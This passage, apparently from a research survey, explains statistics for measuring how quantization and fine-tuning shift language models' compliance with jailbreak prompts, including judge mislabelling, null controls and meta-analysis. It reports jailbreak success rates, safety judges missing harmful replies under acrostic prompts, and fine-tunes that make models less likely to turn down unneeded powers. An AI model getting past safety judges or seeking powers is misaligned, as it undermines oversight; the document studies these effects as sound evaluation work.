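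Pretraining also has its own random seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 models with a billion weights each, made by three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They ran the same safety training on each model with two different seeds and measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, although the intervals around these estimates are wide.

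Which prompts the models did not refuse depended even more on the pretraining run. Across prompts, the non-refusal rates of two models had a correlation of 0.984 if they came from the same run, 0.811 if they came from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 if they came from separate runs on different data.

Chang and colleagues measured refusal, not how refusal changes under an intervention. Still, their result suggests that some of the difference between a Llama model and a Qwen model may come from chance in pretraining. Outside researchers can't find out how much, because they can't repeat Meta's or Alibaba's pretraining runs.

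### The standard error of a paired shift

Kaya's quantization study shows how to calculate the noise that comes from the choice of prompts. Kaya sent 400 held-out adversarial requests to Llama-3.2-3B and to a 4-bit copy of it. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the copy with 34.8%. The original alone complied with 54 requests, the copy alone complied with 13, and both models' responses to the other 333 got the same label.

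Let $b$ and $c$ be the numbers of prompts that changed in each direction. Give each of the $b$ prompts a value of 1, each of the $c$ prompts a value of −1 and the rest 0. The size of the shift is the average of these values, $(b-c)/n$. Their variance is the average of their squares, $(b+c)/n$, minus the square of their average. Dividing the variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error:

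$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The model stopped complying on 54 of the 400 prompts and started complying on 13, so compliance fell by 41/400, or 10.3 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{67-4.2}/400$, or 2.0 points, giving a 95% interval of about 6.4 to 14.1 points. Kaya's interval, from repeatedly resampling the prompts, is 6.2 to 14.0.

Treating the two rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts would give a standard error of 3.4 points. Making up for that loss of precision would take three times as many prompts, whereas pairing requires no extra data. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is 11 points without pairing or repeated answers and 2 to 4 points with both.

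The formula applies to one reply per prompt. With several replies, the experimenter calculates each prompt's change in refusal rate and divides the standard deviation of those changes by $\sqrt{n}$.

Both versions assume that the prompts are independent, which is false if some are rewordings of others. Kaplan wrote 30 questions in six wordings each and treated the 180 prompts as 30 independent units. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make a standard error a third of its correct size.

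### How many prompts a difference between models needs

To compare two models, the experimenter subtracts one shift from the other. If the models' changes on a given prompt are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

On the same 400 requests, 4-bit quantization lowered compliance by 2.3 points in Qwen2.5-3B and raised it by 3.8 points in Qwen3-4B. Neither shift was significant after Kaya corrected for multiple tests. But a significant result in Llama and a non-significant one in Qwen don't by themselves show that the models differ. Showing that requires a test of the difference between their shifts. Kaya's intervals imply that Llama's shift differs from Qwen2.5-3B's by 8.0 points (standard error about 2.9) and from Qwen3-4B's by 14.1 points (standard error about 2.7). These particular builds therefore appear to differ.

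For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. The number of prompts needed for each model is then

$$n=\frac{2.8^2\,(v_A+v_B)}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of a model's change on a single prompt. In the Llama example, $v$ is $67/400-0.1025^2$, or 0.157. The table assumes that both models have this variance and that the intervention's average effect across them is 5 points. Detecting the average effect takes about 250 prompts per model.

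| Effect in model A | Effect in model B | Difference | Prompts per model to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | 10 points | about 250 |
| 7.5 points | 2.5 points | 5 points | about 980 |
| 6.25 points | 3.75 points | 2.5 points | about 3,900 |

In the last row, the difference is half the size of the average effect, and detecting it takes sixteen times as many prompts. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), where an interaction is a difference in an effect's size between two groups. The required sample quadruples because the difference has twice the standard error of the average effect, and it quadruples again because the difference is half as large.

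The rule assumes equal group sizes and variances, and it compares the difference with the average effect across both groups. The standard error of the difference is only $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the effect in one group, so detecting a difference half as large as that effect takes eight times as many prompts per model. The rule is also of little use when models move in opposite directions. Shifts of +10 and −10 points average zero, but the 20-point difference between them is easy to detect.

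The claim that one model is somewhat more sensitive than another is much harder to test. With SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts and one reply to each, an experimenter could reliably detect a difference between the two models in the table only if it were at least about 7.5 points. A study that is too small also tends to overestimate any difference it detects. Gelman calculates that an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When it does detect one, its estimate is on average more than three times the true difference.

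These numbers cover only the noise from prompts and replies. For fine-tunes, the experimenter must also add the variance from training seeds.

### Fixing the comparison and holding out prompts

Selecting the largest effects from an exploratory test has a similar result, because large estimates are often large partly by chance. Kaya explored with 200 prompts before using the 400 held-out ones. The shifts in compliance were:

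| Model | Exploration | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −14.5 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.0 points | +3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +5.0 points | −2.3 points |

The exploratory result for Qwen3-4B looked convincing on its own, with an interval of 5 to 15 points. Someone who stopped there would have reported a strong effect in the opposite direction to Llama's. Similarly, Kaplan found that one measure fell by about 18 points in a small pilot and by 12 points with new questions.

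Naming one primary comparison in advance also reduces the risk of a false positive. Nine models form 36 pairs, so even if no models differed, tests at the 5% level would find about two "significant" differences on average. If all the pairs matter, the experimenter can use Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that applies this correction across every pair, so the user can't correct only for the comparisons that look interesting.

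A plan is more convincing if readers can check its date. Kaya recorded each registered test before collecting its data, but did so in a private code repository whose history is available on request. A public registry would have been better evidence of when the tests were recorded.

### Null perturbations

A null perturbation shows how much the measurements vary when nothing important has changed. Kaya used 8-bit copies of the models for this, since rounding to 8 bits hardly affects the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text. Rerunning the original Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B under greedy decoding reproduced every reply exactly, so the software added no noise.

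Churn, the share of prompts whose label changes, is weak evidence that an intervention did anything. In a test where the reply had already begun to comply, the 8-bit copies changed the label on 9.6% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% in Qwen3-4B. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the net shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all with intervals that included zero. When replies were sampled, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, almost as many as the 19.4% on which a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy disagreed.

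The null comparison has to be run on every model, because a change in 10% of labels would be normal for Llama-3.2-3B but unusual for Qwen3-4B. On the held-out requests, compliance changed by −1.3 points in Llama's 8-bit copy (interval −3.8 to +1.0). It dropped by 10.3 points in the 4-bit copy, which is well outside that range.

The simplest null comparison for a fine-tuned model or a decoding setting is to sample the same model twice. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and setting. On one set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

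A non-significant result is not enough to conclude that a model did not change. Experimenters usually choose a margin in advance and check whether the 90% interval of the shift lies inside it. Kaya's margin was 5 points either way. On the held-out requests, the 90% intervals for the two Qwen models run from roughly −6 to +1 and from +1 to +7, so neither result shows that 4-bit quantization left the model unchanged.

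### Weight changes of the same size

Kaya then tested whether Llama would have responded in the same way to any weight change as large as 4-bit rounding. If $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the rounding error, the 4-bit copy has weights $W+E$. Kaya made one copy with weights $W-E$, which reverses the sign of every error. Kaya made three more by shuffling the errors within small groups of weights, and another three by replacing the errors with random noise. In all seven, the change to each row of weights was as large as in the 4-bit copy.

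The table gives the percentage-point shifts in harmful output. The Llama column comes from the held-out requests and the Qwen column from the test in which the reply had already begun to comply, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Change to the weights | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Rounding error reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Errors shuffled (three copies) | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 |
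| Random noise (three copies) | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 |
| Average of the six random copies | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Half the rounding error | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Twice the rounding error | −17.8 | +10.7 |

The shifts caused by random weight changes averaged close to zero in both models, and reversing the real rounding error reversed the sign of the estimated shift. The reversed copies' shifts were not significant on their own, but each differed clearly from the shift in the real 4-bit copy. Kaya concludes that the particular pattern of rounding errors determines the direction of each shift, and that neither model tends to move that way whenever its weights change by that much.

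"4-bit quantization" covers many different interventions, because the rounding error depends on each model's weights and on the software used. AWQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the rounded values, reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from the program llama.cpp, produced no significant shift in either model. Comparing one quantized copy of each model can therefore show that those copies differ, but not that Llama generally becomes more cautious at 4 bits.

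The drop in Llama isn't clearly an improvement in safety either. The 4-bit copy's refusal rate was also 5.7 points higher on harmless requests written like jailbreaks, though Kaya had not planned that comparison.

The random copies also don't fully establish how unusual the real rounding error is. The shifts in Llama's six random copies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the real copy's shift is less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's interval for that average, −4.0 to +1.8, covers uncertainty about the prompts but treats the six copies as fixed. Each weight change of this size may shift Llama's behavior by a different amount, sometimes a large one, and 4-bit rounding may have happened to produce a large negative shift. Testing a few dozen random copies would help settle this.

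The study also covers only three models, with 3 to 4 billion weights, from two developers, and it uses one greedy reply per prompt, capped at 128 tokens. Kaya ran the full set of matched changes only in the two cases that had shown a shift. In Qwen3-4B, which had shown none, Kaya tested four of the changes, and all stayed within 1.1 points of the original. Which model looked sensitive also depended on the test. Llama shifted only when it wrote the whole reply itself, and Qwen2.5-3B shifted only when the reply had already begun to comply. Human labels agreed on the direction of the Qwen2.5-3B shift but gave a larger estimate.

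### The same controls for fine-tuning

A fine-tune changes refusal through chance in the training run, the training procedure, the size of the weight change and the content of the examples. Different controls isolate these causes:

- Repeating the same recipe with a new seed shows how much results vary by chance.
- Training on the model's own answers, as in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, shows what the procedure does when the examples contain little that is new.
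- Training on different answers to the same questions isolates the content of the answers.
- Adding a random update of equal size shows whether size alone could explain the effect.

Kaplan studied harmful training data by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions answered with subtly bad advice, and fine-tuning controls on correct answers to the same questions. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 78.6% after training on correct advice and 62.3% after training on bad advice. Without the control, the whole 24.8-point drop would seem to come from the bad advice, but about a third of it also appeared after training on correct advice. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 35 harmful requests.

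The same experiment shows why researchers should test every model in every condition. Kaplan also measured how often models turned down resources or powers they didn't need. Relative to the control, training on bad advice lowered this rate by 31 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason before answering. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell by 12 points with reasoning on, which is the default, and by 43 points with reasoning off. Testing Qwen only in its default mode would have made it look much less sensitive than Llama.

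A random update used as a control should match the fine-tuning update in more than overall size. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) found that fine-tuning updates concentrate more of their size in a few directions than random matrices do, so ordinary random noise is an imperfect match. One solution is to multiply the update $\Delta W$ in each layer by random rotations on both sides, which changes its directions but preserves its size and how concentrated it is. The experimenter can also test the reversed update, $W-\Delta W$, and scaled versions, as Kaya did for rounding. Each model needs several random updates, since any one of them may have an effect of its own.

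Controls for the content of training answers can fail if the answers also differ in other ways. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to compare training on ordinary answers with training on refusals. The ordinary set had 1,000 distinct answers, but the two refusal sets had only 1 and 154. Models trained on the refusals began to refuse indiscriminately, and the comparison couldn't separate the effect of training on refusals from the effect of repetition. A better control would have used equally varied refusals.

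To compare two models, the experimenter should first subtract each model's control shift, which is the change caused by training it on its own answers. Suppose a fine-tune lowers refusal by 12 points in one model and 5 in another, while the control lowers it by 8 and 1. The new content then accounts for 4 points in both models, and the 7-point difference comes from how they respond to the training procedure. Subtracting the controls adds their noise to the result, so the controls need as many seeds and prompts as the fine-tunes.

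## Checking that the judge does not create the difference

More seeds and prompts make a measured shift more precise, but they can't correct wrong labels. A judge may mislabel one model's replies more often than another's, or mislabel more replies after an intervention than before it. Either problem can make two models appear to respond differently to the intervention when they don't.

### How labelling errors distort a shift

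Two rates describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of harmful replies that it labels harmful, and its specificity $c$ is the share of all other replies that it labels not harmful. If a model's true harm rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$m=s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)$$

where the second term counts the false alarms. If $s$ and $c$ stay the same before and after the intervention, the measured shift is the true shift multiplied by $s+c-1$. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, a true rise of 10 points appears as 8.5 points. With 0.6 and 0.9, it appears as only 5. A judge that had the first pair of values on Llama's replies and the second on Qwen's would make Llama look 1.7 times as sensitive to the same true rise.

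Errors that change with the intervention can create a shift from nothing. Suppose the true harm rate stays at 30% and specificity at 0.95, but fine-tuning alters the model's style and the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The measured harm rate then falls from 30.5% to 24.5%. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives the general formula, in which 0 marks the values before the intervention and 1 those after it:

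$$m_1-m_0=(s_0+c_0-1)(p_1-p_0)+(s_1-s_0)\,p_1-(c_1-c_0)(1-p_1)$$

Testing more prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

The judge's false alarms matter most in models that rarely give harmful answers. At a true harm rate of 2%, a fall in the judge's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the measured rate by 0.4 percentage points, but a fall in its specificity from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the measured rate by 3.9 points.

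Comparing each rise in harm rate with the judge error needed to produce it helps identify which findings a small error could explain. Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate rose by 1.8 points after the maths fine-tune, and a 2-point drop in the judge's specificity would be enough to produce this rise. OLMo-2-13B's rose by 23 to 35 points from a baseline of 1%, which judge error could explain only if the judge had started flagging roughly a quarter to a third of harmless replies.

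Measuring in log-odds makes the problem worse at low harm rates, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 labels two models whose true log-odds of harm both rise by 1.12. Its labels show a rise of 0.95 in a model that starts at a 30% harm rate, but only 0.27 in one that starts at 1%, because false alarms make up most of the second model's measured rate.

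### Judges make different errors on different models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models. On replies to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Because half of the replies in each test were harmful, guessing would score 50%, and $s+c-1$ equals twice the accuracy minus 1. This gives −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. A negative value means a true rise in harm would show up as a fall.

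These figures make the judge look worse than it would on an ordinary test set, because the human labellers saw only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That filter removed most plain refusals, which are easy to label. Still, the gap between the two models suggests that a judge validated on one model may be less reliable on another.

A similar gap appears outside safety. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. The value of $s+c-1$ was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's grades put it 12.7 points behind.

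One suspected cause of the difference is that judges favor models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) had models from four families compare pairs of answers, and each family's judge favored its own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 points more than the other judges did. That study measured general preference, and the evidence from safety tests is weaker. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong own-family preference except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested models as counsellors, with GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini model judging which replies were harmful. The two judges agreed 62% of the time on replies from Gemini 2.5 and 41% of the time on replies from Llama 3.1, but the differences didn't correspond to model family.

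If a judge is equally lenient towards one family before and after an intervention, much of the leniency cancels when the experimenter subtracts one harm rate from the other, so it distorts the shift less than the harm rates themselves. But the intervention might remove the leniency. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge's preference for its own family is closely tied to how much probability it assigns to the text. Fine-tuning a model on human-written answers could make its replies less probable to a judge from the same family, which could then be more likely to rate them as harmful. This is speculative, but using a judge from an unrelated family is an easy precaution.

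### Human labels in the quantization study

Kaya checked the judge, Qwen2.5-14B, against human labels in the test where the reply had already begun to comply. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand, without knowing which copy of the model had written them, and used Llama Guard 3 as a second judge.

| Model | Agreement of judge and human | Kappa | Shift by judge (points) | Shift by Llama Guard | Shift by human labels |
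|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 0.50 | +6.2 | +11.0 | +19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 0.60 | 0.0 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90% | 0.52 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −4.0 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Raw agreement is highest for Qwen3-4B largely because few of its replies were harmful, so two raters who called nearly everything harmless would usually agree. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement exceeded the chance-corrected figure by 33 to 41 points for all 21 judges it tested.

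All three sources of labels identify Qwen2.5-3B as the model that shifted, but they give different sizes for the shift. The judge labeled 21.1% of that model's replies harmful, while Kaya labeled 38.3% harmful. When the judge labeled a reply harmful, Kaya agreed 86% to 92% of the time. These figures imply that the judge's sensitivity is about 0.5 and that $s+c-1$ is about 0.45. If the judge made the same errors on both copies, the 6.2-point shift it measured would correspond to a true shift of about 14 points.

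The human estimate of 19.4 points is uncertain, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had found only one reply harmful, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had found neither harmful. Each of those 25 stands for about 16 prompts, so a single one in which Kaya found one harmful reply moves the estimate by 2.8 points. The 101 pairs contribute only 4.4 of the 19.4 points, and the rest comes from a few of the other pairs. The direction of the difference is more certain, because among the 101 pairs Kaya found only the 4-bit copy's reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9.

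### Replies that stop early or make no sense

Much of the disagreement came from unfinished replies. 85% of the replies from the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B reached Kaya's 128-token cap. Many opened with something like a refusal, then began to comply, and were cut off at about that point. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. They disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the complete ones.

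The cap on reply length doesn't seem to have created the shift. On 150 prompts, the judge measured a rise of 4.0 points with the usual cap and 6.0 points with a cap three times as long. But a cap cuts off more replies from models that write longer ones, so it can affect models unequally. The simplest remedy is to raise the cap until nearly every reply finishes. Discarding unfinished replies is worse, because the replies that remain may be mostly short refusals. In Kaya's study, it would also have left only 33 pairs for Qwen2.5-3B.

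Incoherent replies need their own label, which Kaya's judge had. Larsen warns that compliance may have been lowest at a temperature of 1 because the text was less coherent. Suppose an intervention lowers a model's harm rate from 20% to 14% but raises its share of incoherent replies from 0 to 30%. The harm rate among coherent replies is still 20%, so there is no sign that the model has become better at refusing.

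### Refusals in different words

Keyword matching fails when an intervention changes the wording of a model's refusals. If a model opens its refusals with "I'm sorry" before fine-tuning and "That would be illegal" afterwards, matching against a list of apologies will count the new refusals as compliance. Such lists also match some models' refusals better than others', as Howard and colleagues found with their own list.

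Language-model judges can recognize a refusal in new words, but style also affects their verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that an apology at the start of a reply can shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. A fine-tune that removes apologies could therefore raise the measured harm rate without making the content more harmful. To test for this, an experimenter can delete the opening apology from a sample of replies and run the judge again.

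### Labelling a sample from every condition

The best check is for people to label a random sample of replies from every model, both before and after the intervention, without knowing which is which. A single accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines an automatic scorer for claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. Its overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was high at 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one type of prompt to 33.3% under another, though the samples were small. On 300 matched cases, the difference between two prompts was 9.3 points with the scorer's labels but only 2.3 with the reference labels, which came from another language model.

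Oversampling difficult replies is a good way to find a judge's mistakes, but the results need reweighting before they apply to the whole test set. Estimating error rates reliably also takes many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates, when those rates are around 20% to 30%, takes about 292 truly negative replies per condition.

### Correcting the measured shift

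An experimenter who knows the judge's error rates can solve the first formula for the true harm rate:

$$p=\frac{m+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models. In the example where sensitivity dropped from 0.9 to 0.7, the estimator returns the correct 30% before and after fine-tuning if the experimenter uses the error rates measured for each condition. If the experimenter uses the earlier sensitivity for both, the corrected rate after fine-tuning is 22.9%, and the false drop is 7.1 points instead of the 6 points seen without correction.

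Fiedler saw the same failure in real data. Applying one shared correction to both models turned Gemma's apparent 12.7-point deficit in biology into a 33-point deficit. Correcting each model separately avoids this but requires more labels than most studies collect. With 48 labelled replies per condition, Crayton's correction gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's average error directly, without using sensitivity or specificity. For a shift, in its simplest form, it is

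$$\hat\Delta=\Delta^{\text{judge}}_{\text{all}}+\left(\Delta^{\text{human}}_{\text{labelled}}-\Delta^{\text{judge}}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Suppose the judge finds a 6-point fall in harm over 400 prompts. People then label both replies to a random 100 of these prompts and find a 1-point rise, while the judge's labels for the same 100 show a 5-point fall. The difference gives a correction of +6 points, which brings the estimated shift to zero. If the human and judge labels imply different changes on 20 of the 100 prompts, the correction alone has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Labelling four times as many prompts would halve that error.

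A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's labels less weight when they track the human ones poorly. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler recommends publishing $s+c-1$ for each model, along with the difference between models and its interval, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or the difference is large.

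### A second judge and harmless prompts

A second judge costs much less than human labels and shows whether a result depends on the choice of judge. In an analysis of 141 replies from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*).

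Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems because judges can make the same mistakes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven safety judges on Chinese replies from four models. No judge had both the highest sensitivity and the fewest false alarms, and all seven missed more harmful replies when the prompts used acrostics. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found kinds of request on which its judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Human labels are needed to settle disagreements between judges about which model shifted more, and a small human-labeled sample is worthwhile even when the judges agree.

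An easy way to check for false alarms is to run the judge on replies to harmless prompts. Hardly any of these replies are harmful, so the share that the judge flags is close to $1-c$ for replies of that kind. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge configurations on conversations with AI companions, and this share ranged from 3% to 90%. If the share rises after the intervention in only one model, the judge may be creating the difference between models. A low share is less conclusive, because the judge may more often flag refusals of harmful requests, which mention dangerous subjects that ordinary replies don't.

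The same prompts also show whether a model has become more careful or just less able to answer, which was unclear from Qwen3-0.6B's lower harm rate after fine-tuning.

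## Estimating how much the effect varies across models

An experimenter who trusts the labels can use the measured shifts to estimate how much an intervention's effect varies between models. Kaya's test of 4-bit copies on 400 held-out jailbreak prompts gives three shifts. A negative shift means the 4-bit copy complied less often than the original. Each shift's standard error is the width of its confidence interval divided by 3.92.

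| Model | Shift in compliance (points) | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | −14.0 to −6.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | −6.5 to +2.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | +0.2 to +7.5 | 1.9 |

Llama's shift differs clearly from both Qwen shifts, as calculated earlier. The two Qwen shifts also differ from each other, by 6.1 points (interval 0.5 to 11.7), so the effect varies within the Qwen family as well as between Llama and Qwen.

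These comparisons combine the standard errors as if the errors in the shifts were unrelated. But all three models answered the same prompts, so the errors may be correlated. If their correlation is $\rho$, the standard error of a difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

The standard error of the difference is smaller than the simpler formula gives when $\rho$ is positive and larger when it is negative. An experimenter who has the individual labels can avoid estimating $\rho$ by subtracting one model's change from the other's on each prompt and computing the standard error of the mean difference.

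### Measuring the spread

Comparing models in pairs gets unwieldy when there are more than a few. Statisticians who combine the results of medical trials instead describe the whole set with four quantities. The values below are calculated by treating Kaya's three shifts as independent.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran's Q | Do the shifts differ by more than noise would produce? | 26.8, where noise alone would give about 2 |
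| I² | How much of the variation between the measured shifts is real? | 93% |
| Tau ($\tau$) | How far do the true shifts typically lie from their average? | 7.1 points |
| Prediction interval | Where would the shift in a new model fall? | −107 to +102 points |

Q adds up the squared distances between the $k$ shifts $d_i$ and their weighted average $\bar d$, giving more weight to the more precise shifts:

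$$Q=\sum_i w_i(d_i-\bar d)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\text{SE}_i^2}$$

If all the models had the same true shift, Q would be about $k-1$ on average. Noise alone would produce a value of 26.8 from three models less than twice in a million tries. (Kaya also reports a "Cochran's Q", but that is a different test with the same name, which compares rates on matched prompts.)

The next two quantities come from the amount by which Q exceeds $k-1$:

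$$I^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q},\qquad \tau^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i-\sum w_i^2/\sum w_i}$$

Tau is a better number to report than I² because it measures the size of the differences between models, while I² also depends on how precisely each shift was measured. If Kaya had used four times as many prompts and found the same shifts, the added precision would raise I² from 93% to 98%, but tau would hardly change, going from 7.1 to 7.3 points.

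With tau included in the weights, the average shift $\hat\mu$ is −2.9 points and its standard error is 4.2. The prediction interval combines the uncertainty about that average with the spread of the models around it:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}$$

The multiplier $t$ is 12.7 for three models, because three shifts are far too few to measure a spread, and the resulting interval is wider than the range of possible shifts. Some statisticians use $k-1$ degrees of freedom instead of $k-2$, which gives −38 to +32 points, still too wide to be useful. Tau itself has a 95% interval of about 3 to 44 points. These data leave little doubt that the three models differ, but they provide almost no information about a fourth.

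Testing more models helps, up to a limit. The next table assumes 400 prompts per model and the same average and tau however many models are tested.

| Models tested | 95% interval for the average shift | Prediction interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −21.1 to +15.3 | −107.4 to +101.6 |
| 10 | −8.2 to +2.3 | −20.0 to +14.2 |
| 20 | −6.3 to +0.5 | −18.1 to +12.3 |
| 100 | −4.4 to −1.5 | −17.0 to +11.2 |

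Testing a hundred models would establish that 4-bit rounding lowers compliance on average, but compliance could still plausibly rise by 11 points in the next model. Testing more models couldn't narrow the prediction interval much further, because most of its width comes from real differences between models.

Tau also depends on the test. It is about 4 points for Kaya's other test, in which the reply had already begun to comply.

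### How much the prompts matter

The Q of 26.8 is only approximate because the three models answered the same prompts. If every pair of shifts had the same correlation $\rho$, Q would be roughly $26.8/(1-\rho)$. The lowest correlation that three estimates can all share is −0.5, which gives a Q of about 18. That is still well above 6.0, the value Q would exceed 5% of the time from noise alone.

Similarity between the prompts is a more serious concern. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) grouped prompts by meaning in four sets of automated attacks and found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Dividing Kaya's Q by 1.3 leaves 20.6, which is still strong evidence. Dividing it by 5.6 leaves 4.8, which noise would exceed 9% of the time. Kaya's jailbreak prompts are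 probably more varied than those automated attacks, so the right correction is likely closer to 1.3, though this is worth checking.

### A regression for every reply

Q and tau start from one number per model. A mixed-effects logistic regression uses every reply and estimates the different sources of variation together. If $a$ is 1 after the intervention and 0 before it, the log-odds that model $m$ from family $f$ refuses prompt $x$ are

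$$\log\frac{p_{mx}}{1-p_{mx}}=\alpha_m+u_x+v_{mx}+(\beta+b_f+c_m)\,a$$

- $\alpha_m$ is the model's typical log-odds of refusal before the intervention.
- $u_x$ allows for prompts that models in general refuse more or less often.
- $v_{mx}$ allows for a model that is unusually strict or lenient on one prompt. It also links that model's replies before and after the intervention.
- $\beta$ is the average effect of the intervention.
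- $b_f$ is the difference between the family's effect and that average, with standard deviation $\tau_F$ across families.
- $c_m$ is the difference between the model's effect and its family's, with standard deviation $\tau_M$ within families.

The terms $u$, $v$, $b$ and $c$ are random effects, which the regression treats as draws from bell curves centred on zero, whose widths it estimates. The total variance between models is $\tau^2=\tau_F^2+\tau_M^2$, now in log-odds. In the R package lme4, a close equivalent is `refused ~ treated + (treated | family/model) + (treated | prompt) + (1 | model:prompt)`. The term `(treated | prompt)` also lets the effect vary from prompt to prompt.

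Studies of accuracy already use similar regressions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) includes separate random effects for the family, the model and the variant. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) gives each family its own starting level and its own slope for model size, and warns that omitting such terms makes confidence intervals too narrow.

Leaving out $b_f$ and $c_m$ treats prompts as the only source of variation, which can make the interval much too narrow. For Kaya's shifts, it gives an average of −2.6 points with an interval of −4.9 to −0.4, which seems to show that 4-bit rounding makes chat models more cautious. Allowing for differences between models widens the interval to −21 to +15, which doesn't support that claim. With ten times as many prompts, the first interval would shrink to −3.4 to −1.9, making the claim look stronger, while the second would barely change.

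Messing found the same problem with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Standard errors that ignored those choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between models' answers, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

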